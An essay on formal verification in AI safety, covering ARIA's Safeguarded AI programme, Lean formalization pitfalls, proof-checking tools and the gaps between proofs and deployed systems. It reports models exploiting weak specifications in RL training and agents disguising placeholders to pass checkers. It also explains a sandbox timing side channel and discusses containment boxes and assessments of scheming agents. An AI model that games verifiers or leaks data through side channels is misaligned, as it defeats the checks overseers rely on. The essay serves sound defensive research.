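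ARIA then dropped the next round of funding for physical applications. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that ARIA had wanted to show a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service, assuming that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", but developers released such models faster than it had projected, which removed the opening for an alternative.

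Ammann, who has since taken over from Dalrymple as director, published a new plan, also called *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann), in May 2026. The plan adds a political reason for the change. A timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society harder to attack, beginning with cybersecurity. Physical systems remain a later goal.

Software is a good place to start for technical reasons. A program is already a formal object, so the gap between the model and the thing itself is much smaller than it is for a tank or a virus. HACMS, an American military research programme, showed that the approach can work when its formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by hired testers, even aboard a helicopter with a crew. The obstacle was human labour, which grew quickly with the size of the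 program, but AI may now reduce it. The need is also greater because, as ARIA's call for proposals puts it, a defender has to secure every entry point while an attacker needs only one working chain of exploits.

But this is a different project from the one the framework describes. A verified firewall limits what outsiders can do to a power station, but not what an AI system inside it chooses to do. The critic from the workshop said before the change that software security would be a great improvement but was not really an AI safety agenda. Others replied that good security keeps powerful models from being stolen and helps confine untrusted AI systems. One of the newly funded projects is about containing AI agents, which is closer to the original aim.

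ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, and their targets include code on millions of Android devices. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA asks for components good enough for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties and a clear statement of which attacks the proofs cover. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. These attacks are important because one that succeeds against a correct proof must have used something the stated assumptions left out. Applications for another round close on 31 October 2026, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

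The programme's page does not yet describe a finished system with a verified guarantee. The most concrete progress it reports in a physical setting comes from a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and begun working with companies. The planned demonstration of a gatekeeper controlling something physical has not happened, but the programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call the programme a failure.

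The tools may remain useful after these changes. Ammann describes certificates that an AI system would search for and a small program would check. In the tank example, the range from 100 to 500 is one. Once somebody proposes it, checking that no step leads out of it is routine. Nobody could write such a certificate by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but an AI system might learn one.

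She also wants specifications that compare outcomes, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for the water tank, because if nobody pumps water in, the level falls below 100 centimetres within three and a half hours at most, so even a terrible controller does no worse. Comparing the controller with the one the town already uses would make more sense. Ammann treats the choice of acceptable risk as a problem for social scientists as well as mathematicians, and part of the programme's funding goes to methods for letting the people affected take part in that choice.

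### Where specifications already exist

Safety specifications are furthest ahead in software, where programmers have produced verified compilers, cryptographic code and operating-system kernels. Each specification states how the program must behave for every permitted input. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to translate old programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many common security holes. The old program would supply most of the specification, since the new one must do the same thing. They also require the new program to be free of certain kinds of vulnerability, which conflicts with the first requirement wherever the old program has one. They resolve this by restricting the inputs in their world model, but somebody has to decide which inputs the old program was meant to handle.

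Control engineers routinely write specifications that require a drone or other machine to stay inside a safe region, or that limit the probability that a robot hits something. Aircraft controllers and medical device software also have such specifications. Ammann counts passenger aviation and railways among the fields where methods like these are already useful.

Engineers can sometimes specify how a whole system should behave even when they can't specify some of its parts. For example, nobody can formally define what it means to recognize a pedestrian in a camera image, but they can define what it means for a self-driving car to keep its distance, and verify the whole car against that definition. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a ranked set of rules for the situations the designers have modelled, and a smaller set of core rules that a backup system maintains everywhere else. Dickson notes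 that this is still far from a proof that the car will not crash.

Some devices need a very short specification. A computer should refuse access to anyone without the right credentials, and an AI chip could be built to stop working outside a certain region or after a certain date. Dalrymple and colleagues consider these easy first targets, though the chip is something they would like to see built.

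Their other examples are much further from being specifications. They want a household robot to ensure that no harm comes to people, a medical system to diagnose diseases precisely, and a climate system to keep the ecosystem healthy. These goals are stated in ordinary language, and most of the work of turning them into specifications remains. Ammann's list of possible applications, from vaccine supply chains to clinical trials, is likewise a list of systems that the programme hopes to model.

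Fields that have safety specifications had mostly settled on measurable limits before anyone considered putting AI in charge. Aviation authorities had minimum distances between aircraft, and makers of medical devices had maximum doses. When an AI system takes over such a task, its developers can use the existing limits and start proving that the system stays within them. Nobody has agreed on such limits for an AI system that gives advice, runs a company or does alignment research.

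## Putting a statement into Lean and checking submitted proofs

The water tank's specification takes only a few lines and uses units everybody already agrees on, while ARC's conjecture about circuits takes longer to write down. In both cases somebody has to turn words into a statement that a proof checker can read, and people who do this carefully in Lean follow roughly the same steps. They write the definitions and the statement, try them on small cases, ask other people to read them, and freeze the result. Then they accept proofs and recheck each one with independent software. Most of these steps are about the statement, because Lean's kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

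### How a statement can compile and still be wrong

An AI system asked to formalize "3/2 = 1.5" can return a proof that 3/2 = 1. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) traces this error to a missing annotation. Unless the author specifies real numbers, Lean treats 3 and 2 as natural numbers and rounds the division down. Both of these lines compile in a file that imports Mathlib, but only the second is what the person wanted.

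```
example : 3 / 2 = 1 := rfl
example : (3 / 2 : ℝ) = 1.5 := by norm_num
```

The same kind of convention can make a safety specification empty. Lean treats 1 and 4 as natural numbers unless another type is specified, and there are no negative natural numbers, so 1 − 4 is 0. Suppose an engineer records the water level as a natural number and requires that it never fall below zero. Every controller meets that requirement, including one that never pumps.

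Mathematicians make subtler versions of this mistake. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (Shum, 2026) describes an attempt to formalize a probability textbook with AI agents. The first Lean definition of variance compiled, but it left out the condition that the sums involved must converge. A Lean function must return a value for every input, and Mathlib gives an integral that doesn't converge the value 0. A distribution with infinite variance could therefore be assigned a variance of 0 and satisfy a specification that limits the variance of some harm. In the repaired version, a user has to prove that the variance exists to get its value.

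Autoformalization, in which an AI system translates informal mathematics into a proof assistant's language, produces errors of this kind and others. Yanahama and Sannai list definitions that don't match the intended concept, missing or extra assumptions, altered goals, and misplaced "for every" or "there exists". Shum warns of proofs that cover only a special case, and of helper theorems that assume the difficult part instead of proving it.

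Sometimes the error is in the source text. An AI agent formalizing the textbook produced a counterexample to one of its theorems, because the theorem relied on a condition that the book had stated elsewhere. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, reports a similar case. After several attempts to formalize number 978 in a well-known list of Erdős's problems, the list's informal version gained several missing conditions, such as that a certain number must not be a power of two. Still, most mistakes come from the translation. Contributors have fixed 291 wrong statements in the collection, and in the two most common types of mistake, which account for 83% of the fixes, the original text was accurate and explicit. The source text will probably cause more trouble in alignment, where many conjectures exist only as informal prose.

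### Writing the no-coincidence conjecture in Lean

The no-coincidence conjecture shows that moving one phrase can change what a statement means. Its first condition is that a single fast program V accepts every circuit C with the rare property P when given a suitable advice string a of at most polynomial length. The second, that V rejects 99% of random circuits, doesn't matter yet. Here are two ways to write the first condition, where ∃ means "there exists", ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and the number k sets the limit on the length of a.

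```
def Intended : Prop :=
  ∃ V, PolyTime V ∧ ∃ k, ∀ C, P C → ∃ a, length a ≤ size C ^ k + k ∧ V C a
def Mistaken : Prop :=
  ∃ V, PolyTime V ∧ ∀ C, P C → ∃ k, ∃ a, length a ≤ size C ^ k + k ∧ V C a
```

Both versions compile once the other names are defined. They differ only in where "∃ k" appears. In the intended version, one number k must work for all circuits. In the mistaken version, a solver can choose k after seeing the circuit, so the length limit has no effect.

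The advice may then list the circuit's output for every input that matters. With n = 10, a circuit has 1,000 gates and the list has about a million entries of 30 bits each, or 31 million bits. V runs the circuit to check each entry and accepts if the list is complete and no output breaks P. It runs in time polynomial in the length of what it reads because the list is so long. V is never wrong about a circuit, and for large n fewer than 1% of random circuits satisfy P, so it meets both conditions. The conjecture becomes a provable theorem about brute-force checking and has nothing to do with the circuits' structure.

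The intended version rules this out because no single k is large enough for every n. The list fits only if k is at least 3 when n is 10, 11 when n is 100, and 68 when n is 1,000.

Whether the misplaced "∃ k" does any harm depends on how PolyTime is defined. If PolyTime measured V's running time against the size of the circuit alone, V would not have time to read the list, and the mistake would be harmless. A reviewer who approved each line separately could therefore miss the problem. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, ran into such errors when AI systems compared research papers with their Lean versions one statement at a time, and added a check on how the statements fit together.

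PolyTime is also the hardest of these names to define. Circuits and the property P involve only finite strings of bits, but polynomial time needs a model of a computer and a way to count its steps. Mathlib has had Turing machines and a definition of polynomial-time computation for some years, which may be enough to state the conjecture. Proofs also need theorems from complexity theory, and Garg's project suggests that Lean's libraries still lacked standard ones in July 2026. Garg used AI agents to formalize papers from the field where economics meets computer science. They finished 20 and partly finished four more. Two of those four depend on complexity theory results missing from the libraries, so Garg assumed the results and is waiting for CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, to mature. Irving's Lean version of a debate theorem didn't need such results because it counts only questions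 to the oracle.

A proof can reasonably assume a standard result, but reviewers then have to check that the assumption is stated correctly. One contributor to the Lean community's chat forum warns that every added axiom "makes the proof twice as hard to trust" (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

### Trying the statement on small cases

The conjecture is false if it is meant to cover every n from 1 upwards, because it fails at n = 1. There, ARC's way of drawing random circuits gives three wires and a single gate, chosen from 40,320 possible gates. Four of the eight inputs end in 0, and P holds if all four of their outputs end in 1. This is true of 4! × 4! = 576 gates, or about 1.4%. V has to accept every one of them, so it can't reject 99% of random circuits.

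This is easy to fix by applying the second condition only when n is above some threshold, which is surely what ARC meant. But an automated researcher given the literal version could submit a refutation within minutes, and the kernel would accept it. People who write formal targets can avoid this mistake by working out the first few cases by hand or with a short program.

They can also prove small facts about each new definition, as *Formal Conjectures* encourages its contributors to do. Tests for the property P would show that it holds for a circuit that flips every bit and fails for a circuit that changes nothing. A test that 3 is odd would have caught the typo that made IsOdd define even numbers. More than a third of the 7,559 statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts of this kind.

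Automated provers are also good at finding bad statements. DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the problems in the collection, and when people check its successes, they mostly find errors in the statements. A proof can also show that a hypothesis is unnecessary. The collection's version of Erdős's problem 124 accidentally included an extra hypothesis, and the AI system Aristotle found a proof that didn't use it.

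Hypotheses that contradict each other require a different test. Suppose that the tank's world model assumes the town always draws at least 2 centimetres a minute, and an engineer adds the assumption that it draws nothing at night. No town fits both. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a proof that every controller is safe, and the proof will be valid. The engineer can guard against this by constructing an example and proving in Lean that it satisfies all the hypotheses. A town that draws 3 centimetres every minute would work for the original model, but the attempt would fail for the new one.

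### What people still have to read

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, sums up the case for this division of labour as "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." He was responding to colleagues who worried that AI systems write faster than anybody can read, and that students were becoming confident about results they could not explain. He answers that in mathematics people need to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. He admits that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, and that shallow reading is as dangerous as ever, but people now have much less text to read properly.

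How much a person must read to check a statement depends on the theorem. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that starts from a chosen theorem and finds every definition that could affect its meaning. It ignores anything that appears only in a proof, because the kernel has checked that, and it treats Mathlib as trustworthy. In a project on Brownian motion, the main theorem depends on 227 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) written for the project, and the tool leaves 14 for a person to read. For a classical theorem of Carleson's about Fourier series, it reduces the number from 1,963 to 5. The reduction is much smaller when most of the content is in the definitions. In Yanahama and Sannai's own project on cryptographic signatures, the tool cut the list by only 27% on average.

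Alignment targets will probably look more like the signatures than like Carleson's theorem. Fourier series have long had settled definitions, and Mathlib contains most of them, but a target about debate or advice strings has to include its own definitions.

The people available may not be able to do this reading. Garg's library contains 986,391 lines of Lean, and its workflow collects each paper's definitions and theorem statements in one short file. His dashboard shows each statement beside the original text for a person to approve, but people have rarely used it. Many of the authors it is meant for can't read Lean, and Garg says he is one of them. He shows the library's definition of Thompson sampling, a standard way of choosing between uncertain options, and says he can't easily tell whether it is right.

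Garg relies instead on AI judges. One language model translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original, and another compares the result with the paper. This catches many mistakes, but Garg points out that the judges come from the same AI system that translated the paper into Lean, so they may miss the same errors. Mismatches between the Lean statements and the paper's are also the most common problem he has found so far. When he describes 20 papers as fully formalized, he means that Lean accepted the proofs and an AI judge accepted the statements.

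Even expert human review leaves errors behind. Every contribution to Formal Conjectures passes through a reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics. After publishing a set of 100 statements for testing AI systems, the team audited them all and found at least 14 that did not match their sources:

| Effect of the error | Statements out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Slightly different problem, at least as hard as the original | 7 |
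| Impossible to prove as stated | 4 |
| Weaker than the original, so an easy proof might pass | 3 |

The 14% figure is a lower bound, and the set included 34 simple test statements, so the rate for research-level theorems could well be higher. The three weakened statements matter most for a formal target. If each of ten targets independently had a 3% chance of being too weak, the chance that at least one was too weak would be about one in four. Unprovable statements are a problem because an AI system may spend a large budget on them and report nothing.

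Weak statements could make up much more than 3% of those that AI systems solve, because training rewards whatever passes and so leads models to exploit weak statements without being asked to. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, Tan (2026) trained open models to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and rewarded them when the verifier accepted a program. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of this gain came from exploiting specifications that were too weak to require the intended program. Tan then removed the faulty tasks and changed the training so that the models could respond to the verifier's error messages. On the cleaned-up benchmark, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs used different tasks and methods, so the difference between their results doesn't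 measure the amount of cheating.

### Freezing the statement

Once reviewers have approved a statement, nobody should change it while people or AI systems are trying to prove it. Formal Conjectures publishes numbered snapshots and ties each one to a particular version of Lean and Mathlib, because a library update can change what a statement means even if its text stays the same. The team puts corrections into the next snapshot, never into an old one. Shum also requires a new review whenever the textbook passage, the Lean statement or a definition that the statement uses changes.

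Freezing a statement early also prevents people from adjusting it to suit a proof. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This settles two of the four alternatives in the official wording of a million-dollar prize problem. OpenAI's Lean file used the statement already in Formal Conjectures and changed only imports, labels and notation, so the people who wrote the statement could not have tailored it to OpenAI's proof. Researchers could protect alignment conjectures in the same way by publishing Lean statements of them before anyone claims a solution.

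Some problems ask for an answer, such as the smallest number with a given property, as well as a proof. In the frozen file, Formal Conjectures leaves one blank for the answer and another for the proof that it is correct. A person still has to check that the answer is informative, because "the smallest number with this property" would be correct but useless. A target that asked for "the best estimator" would have the same weakness.

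### Accepting and rechecking a proof

A submitted file may compile without proving the target statement. The Lean Language Reference recommends a series of checks, each catching more than the one before.

Missing proofs are the simplest problem. The editor puts check marks beside a finished theorem even if it relies on another theorem whose proof is only the placeholder "sorry". Lean records every missing proof as an axiom, so a command that lists a theorem's axioms will reveal the gap. Any axiom beyond the three standard ones in Lean's logic means that the proof is incomplete or that somebody has added an assumption.

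The same list shows whether a proof relies on Lean's compiler for a calculation. The kernel can check the tank's 1,203 cases, but someone with billions of cases might use the compiler because it is faster. The reviewer would then have to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. Independent checking tools can't verify such proofs, and Formal Conjectures does not accept them.

Altered definitions are harder to notice. A submission includes its own code, which can change what a familiar name or symbol refers to, so that the theorem looks the same but means something different. To catch this, a checker has to compare the submission with a reference copy that the submitter couldn't edit. The main tools differ in how much they assume without checking.

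| Tool | What it adds | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| List of axioms | Finds placeholders and added assumptions anywhere in the proof's dependencies | The authors of imported code |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that bypassed it | That the stored files are well formed and the statement means what it appears to mean |
| SafeVerify | Compares the submitted theorem with a reference statement | Imported files |
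| Comparator | Builds the submission in an isolated environment, then compares the statements and rechecks the proof outside it | The isolation, the kernel and the reference statement |

*SafeVerify* is the checker for several websites where people post proofs, including one that pays bounties for theorems, according to its Reservoir page. Contributors to a September 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive noted its limitation with imported files but described it as the best tool then available for checking AI proofs. In December one user there reported solutions, including some by Claude Code, that compiled without placeholders but failed SafeVerify. These failures do not prove bad intent, because a strict comparison can also reject a correct proof over a trivial difference.

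Comparator is stricter still and less convenient. It assumes that the person checking a proof has never compiled it on the same machine, since hostile code could already have tampered with the reference file. Boris Alexeev, who formalizes Erdős problems with AI help, objected that he often works with parts of a solution for a long time before it is finished and has probably compiled it by then. This is less of an obstacle for a formal target, because the organisers write the statement, the solver submits a finished file, and the organisers can run Comparator on a clean machine. Lean's public benchmark for AI formalization already works this way, with people reviewing the problems and Comparator checking the solutions.

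These tools guarantee that the solver proved exactly what the organisers wrote, but they would not detect contradictory hypotheses in the reference statement.

There is also a small chance that the kernel itself has a bug. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a second Lean checker, itself written in Lean, notes that bugs that allow false theorems are rare but tend to occur where nobody thought to test. Rechecking the proof with a kernel that somebody else wrote is therefore more useful than testing the same kernel harder. An error would then have to affect both programs in the same way to go unnoticed, and the recheck takes only extra computing time. The instructions for Comparator on Reservoir describe how to do this with nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Lean's Kernel Arena compares more than a dozen checkers, written in several languages including assembly, on a common set of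 test proofs. Some of them don't yet pass every test.

An OpenAI model recently disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the Lean version of the proof shows what a finished record can look like. The version on Reservoir comes with a transcription of the informal proof, a file that records where the formalization came from and what resources it used, and a list of the axioms, which are only the standard three. A separate repository contains the independent check.

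### How often AI systems can supply the proof

The procedure is worth the effort only if somebody can prove the statements, and the evidence that this is possible has improved quickly. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collects gaps that Lean users left in 78 real projects, each marked "sorry" in an unfinished proof. An AI system has to fill each gap using the project's own definitions. The best system, an agent based on Gemini Flash 3, solved 30.3% of 1,000 such tasks from January 2026. All the systems together solved 35.7%, and standard Lean commands solved 8.4% without AI.

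Error messages helped more than extra attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 15.4% of the tasks when it could make 32 separate guesses, but 27.1% when it could make 16 attempts and read Lean's response after each. Models trained on competition problems did badly on these projects, and they would probably do badly on alignment targets too, since those also depend on unfamiliar definitions. Letson and colleagues don't know how many of their tasks are impossible, so the 35.7% of tasks solved may be a larger share of the solvable ones. They also found agents using a disguised placeholder to get past the check, and had to write a script to remove it.

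These models are already old. In more recent tests by *Formal Conjectures*, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of the audited set of 100 statements in one attempt and 68% when it could use Lean while working. Four of the statements are unprovable, so the highest possible score is 96%. On the separate set of 100 open problems, short runs by several of Google's systems solved none. Since then, 17 have been marked as solved, 13 with a formal proof, while three turned out to have been settled in the literature already. Lean's leaderboard credits one system, Axiom Prover, with 264 hard formalization problems.

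Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle either. Garg estimates that his first 13 papers, and about five more in progress, would have cost $16,416 at list prices, or roughly $900 to $1,300 each. An AI system can also now work on a paper overnight without help. Garg thinks the bottleneck is checking whether the statements are right.

### The review that remains for each target

Lean Atlas provides a starting point for estimating this work. Across the 38 theorems that Yanahama and Sannai report, the median number of declarations left to read is 9, and in the cryptography project the average is 18. The no-coincidence conjecture would require a similar amount of reading, since somebody would have to check the definitions of a gate, a layer, a circuit, its size, its output, the property P, the random draw and polynomial time, and the statement itself. Reviewers who didn't trust a library's definition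 of polynomial time would have several more definitions to read.

Nobody seems to have measured how long such reading takes, and Yanahama and Sannai say they have not. If a competent reviewer needs 15 to 30 minutes per declaration, reading 9 to 18 declarations takes two to nine hours. A second reviewer doubles that, and after a correction both have to reread everything that depends on it. Each target therefore plausibly takes between half a day and a week of expert time. A hundred targets would take one person between ten weeks and two years.

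This leaves out the time to write the definitions, which can be far longer. Tan notes that in the project to check Peter Scholze's theorem, expert mathematicians needed a month to write the statement of one key intermediate theorem in Lean. They were translating mathematics that its inventor had already made precise, whereas somebody formalizing a statement about a model's hidden goals would have to make the idea precise first.

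Miranda is optimistic even about cases like that, because he sees no principled reason why feelings, values and relationships could not be expressed in some formal language. But a reviewer can only check a Lean definition against a concept whose meaning people already agree on. Shum's team caught the error in the definition of variance because probability textbooks agree on what variance is. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same Lean definition of "deception" or "harm" is correct, and more review would not settle it.

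## Judging what a checked proof shows about a real AI system

Suppose that Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of a safety theorem, an independent checker has confirmed it, and the reviewers agree that the statement means what its writers intended. The developers of an AI model still have to decide whether the theorem gives them a reason to release the model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, offers a useful way to think about this. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests software by searching for inputs that break it, and he separates four levels:

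- A property is something people want always or never to be true.
- A specification describes exactly what a system does.
- An implementation is the code that does it.
- Reality is what then happens in the world.

A proof shows that a mathematical description of an implementation meets a specification. The theorem can be correct and still not help the developers if any other step between the desired property and the real system fails.

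### An AI example at each gap

People want an image classifier to label pictures as a person would. Nobody can write that property down exactly, so researchers usually prove that the classifier gives the same label to every picture within a set distance of a given one, where the distance might be the number of pixels that differ. This specification relies on pictures that close together always showing the same thing, but changing a couple of dozen pixels may turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. A classifier proven to label the changed picture "3" then meets the specification but gets the picture wrong.

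*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that this happens with real classifiers. Forty people judged whether alterations to pictures had changed the correct labels. On pictures whose labels had changed, classifiers that better resisted small changes tended to agree with people less often. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to choose the permitted distance carefully and to ask people about ambiguous pictures, because no algorithm can work out their true labels. These results are old, but a better prover would not remove the fault, because it is in the specification.

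The next gap is between the specification and the program that runs. Computers store a network's numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that a correct proof about a network with exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, because precision, hardware and the order of operations all affect its output.

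Ordinary bugs can have the same effect. A language model often processes several texts at once, with filler added to make them equally long, and a "mask" marks the positions it should ignore. The analysed version might use the right mask and the deployed version a wrong one. This need not cause a crash, because both masks have the same shape. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that the proof would still be valid, but for a different computation from the intended one. Their software narrows the gap between the two versions by using one description of the network in Lean to run the model, compute gradients and check safety bounds. The proofs don't cover the fast code for graphics chips, which George and colleagues list as something the user has to trust.

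The last gap is between the running program and the world. Suppose engineers prove that a sandbox, a closed environment for an AI agent's code, sends out only "pass" or "fail" after each test. The agent can still choose how long each test takes. If it finishes quickly to signal a 0 and slowly to signal a 1, anyone who times the answers gets an extra bit from each, and 256 answers are enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Security engineers call this a side channel. The proof is still correct, but its specification leaves out the timing of the answers, much as the water tank's world model left out burst mains.

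### Why Hatfield-Dodds thinks verification is overrated

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it included in a portfolio of safety work, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls his talk and Dickson's essay the two most substantive critiques she knows of.

He argues that proving theorems about a model's weights is hopeless, because even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too big for the tools. A proof that treats those parameters as exact real numbers would also be irrelevant to a model that rounds them. Defenders of formal methods mostly concede this for language models. Researchers who wrote proofs about toy transformers in 2024 found that the computation required grew almost as the cube of the model's width, so proofs for a model 100 times wider would need hundreds of thousands of times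 more computation. ARC's estimators avoid the difficulty by replacing proofs with estimates that are accurate on average.

He also objects that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem without solving it, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. Moving the problem can help, because a page of assumptions is easier to criticise than a network's weights. But threat modelling would produce many of the same assumptions, so the proof is worth the effort mainly where the reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion is long enough for people to get it wrong.

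Finally, he criticizes the idea that AI systems should write verified software instead of acting for themselves. He broadly supports writing such software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. He expects people to keep using learned systems for the tasks machine learning does best, because hand-specified programs will not match them there. He also does not think an AI system will stay a tool for long, because a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and carrying out the answer automatically.

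One of the framework's co-authors replied that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a gatekeeper could admit only solutions that come with proofs. The loop would then do less harm, since the gatekeeper would check every pass through it. But this only works for problems that somebody can state formally, and Hatfield-Dodds is worried about the other problems.

He later explained that he had aimed the talk at academics thinking of moving into AI safety, and that by "overrated" he meant that advocates' claims often seem unrealistic. He had no strong view on how much money the field should get, but he generally favoured projects that extend existing engineering practice over attempts to build a new paradigm.

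### Narrowing where failures can occur

An advocate of formal methods who writes a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI agrees with much of this. He considers proofs about learned weights a dead end, and he expects any formal specification of human values to break once a capable system optimizes against it. He argues instead for verifying ordinary software. An unverified program can fail because the code doesn't match the specification or because the specification doesn't match what people need. Once engineers have proved that the code matches the specification, they can concentrate on whatever the specification left out, including side channels. He treats a proof as one layer of defence among several, each with different weaknesses.

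He suggests two uses for this layer. One is to strengthen the software that protects power grids and computer networks, which would hinder an AI system that had escaped its developers. The other is to build a verified box, in which an AI system can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets the overseers' specification. He thinks a superintelligent system could probably still get out through side channels, but he is betting that AI systems will become extremely good at writing proofs before they become that dangerous. He also admits that specifications work best for code that only computes an answer from its input, and that specifying code that acts on the outside world is much further off.

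*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test from April 2026 that supports his view of ordinary software. Ten AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved in Lean that decompressing any compressed input of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that another AI agent would not know the code had been verified, then told that agent to attack the program. In about 19 hours, the agent ran the program almost 106 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

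The agent found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. When a program requested the largest possible buffer, 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes for bookkeeping. The total exceeded the largest number the runtime could store and wrapped round to 23, so the program got a tiny buffer and then tried to read a huge amount of data into it. The agent also crashed the part of the program that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, with a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes.

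Both bugs were outside the proofs, so a security team that knew which parts the proofs covered would have known where to look. Someone who just wants to open an archive safely gets less help from the proofs, because they need the unproved parts to work too. The main theorem also doesn't mention the size of the output, so on its own it would hold for a program that returned every input unchanged, without compressing anything.

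The framework's co-author who replied to Hatfield-Dodds makes the stronger claim that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit every flaw. The zlib test mildly supports this, since an AI agent took less than a day to find flaws in the unproved parts. But even if the claim is true, it does not show that a system with a proof is safe.

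### Combining results into one assessment

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to weigh many results together, most of which will not be theorems. Bowkis and Buhl argue that this weighing can go badly wrong even if no AI system involved in the research is scheming.

Bowkis and Buhl imagine a developer that uses its current AI agent to help align the next one. The research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and Buhl are concerned that an assessment could look convincing but be wrong. They assume that the first agent is not scheming, and they set aside the possibility that the research finds no solution and everyone knows it.

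Nobody can safely test whether an agent would do serious harm if it could, because the test would have to give it the opportunity. Researchers instead use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, models deliberately trained to have a known fault, and probes of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much each result shows about the new agent. This judgment is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, so individual results will contain errors that reviewers miss. Some of these errors will be unlike any a person would make. For example, an AI doing the research might name a file scheming_test.py and so alert the model that it is being tested.

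Even if every result is right within its stated uncertainty, someone can combine the results wrongly. Bowkis and Buhl imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading and these chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But the papers might all rely on one account of how models behave, such as the idea that training picks out one of many characters a model has learned to imitate. If that account has a 10% chance of being wrong, and such an error would make all ten papers misleading, the probability that all ten mislead is at least 10%, about a million times higher.

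People can easily overlook such connections. Two papers that use the same technique are obviously related, but a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent. For example, suppose you toss two fair coins and record whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help you guess either of the others, but knowing two gives you the third. The connections can also change suddenly. If the next agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at the same time. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the problem, but if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its choice.

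In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. For decades physicists believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous agent before anyone found the error, so the judgement has to be right the first time.

Formal targets would remove some of these errors. Bowkis and Buhl list convincing but false proofs among the mistakes that current models make, and a proof checker would reject all such proofs. The checker shares no weights or training data with the model that wrote the proof. Researchers could also write the whole assessment as a formal argument. Lean would then check that the conclusion follows from the premises, which would expose any missing premise.

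Formal targets would not show how relevant a result is to a real agent, because a theorem about a simplified model is itself a stand-in for a claim about that agent. Checking a proof in Lean also can't establish how likely a premise is to hold for a particular system, or whether two premises are likely to fail together. Theorems can even add hidden dependencies between results. If ten theorems use the same definition of deception and that definition is wrong, all ten become irrelevant.

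Bowkis and Buhl argue that current oversight methods do not solve the problem of combining uncertain and related claims either. Prover-estimator debate does address it, but the estimator's computation may grow exponentially with the number of subclaims, and a safety assessment could depend on hundreds of results.

### Ten premises, eight of them proved

Suppose a developer has trained a model by debate, and its safety assessment depends on ten premises that must all be true. Eight are mathematical, and Lean has accepted proofs of them. The other two are that training brought the debaters close to an equilibrium and that human judges answer the final questions correctly. Specialists have studied the evidence and think each of these is 90% likely. If the two are independent, the probability that all ten premises hold is

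1⁸ × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The argument therefore supports at most 81% confidence. Rechecking the eight proofs with more software, or finding shorter ones, would not change this figure.

The proofs were still valuable. Without them, if specialists had judged each of the eight premises to be 95% likely and all ten were independent, the probability that all ten hold would have been 0.95⁸ × 0.81, or about 54%. The proofs raised it to 81%, and any further increase has to come from the other two premises. An experiment that raised confidence in the judges from 90% to 99% would bring the probability to 89%.

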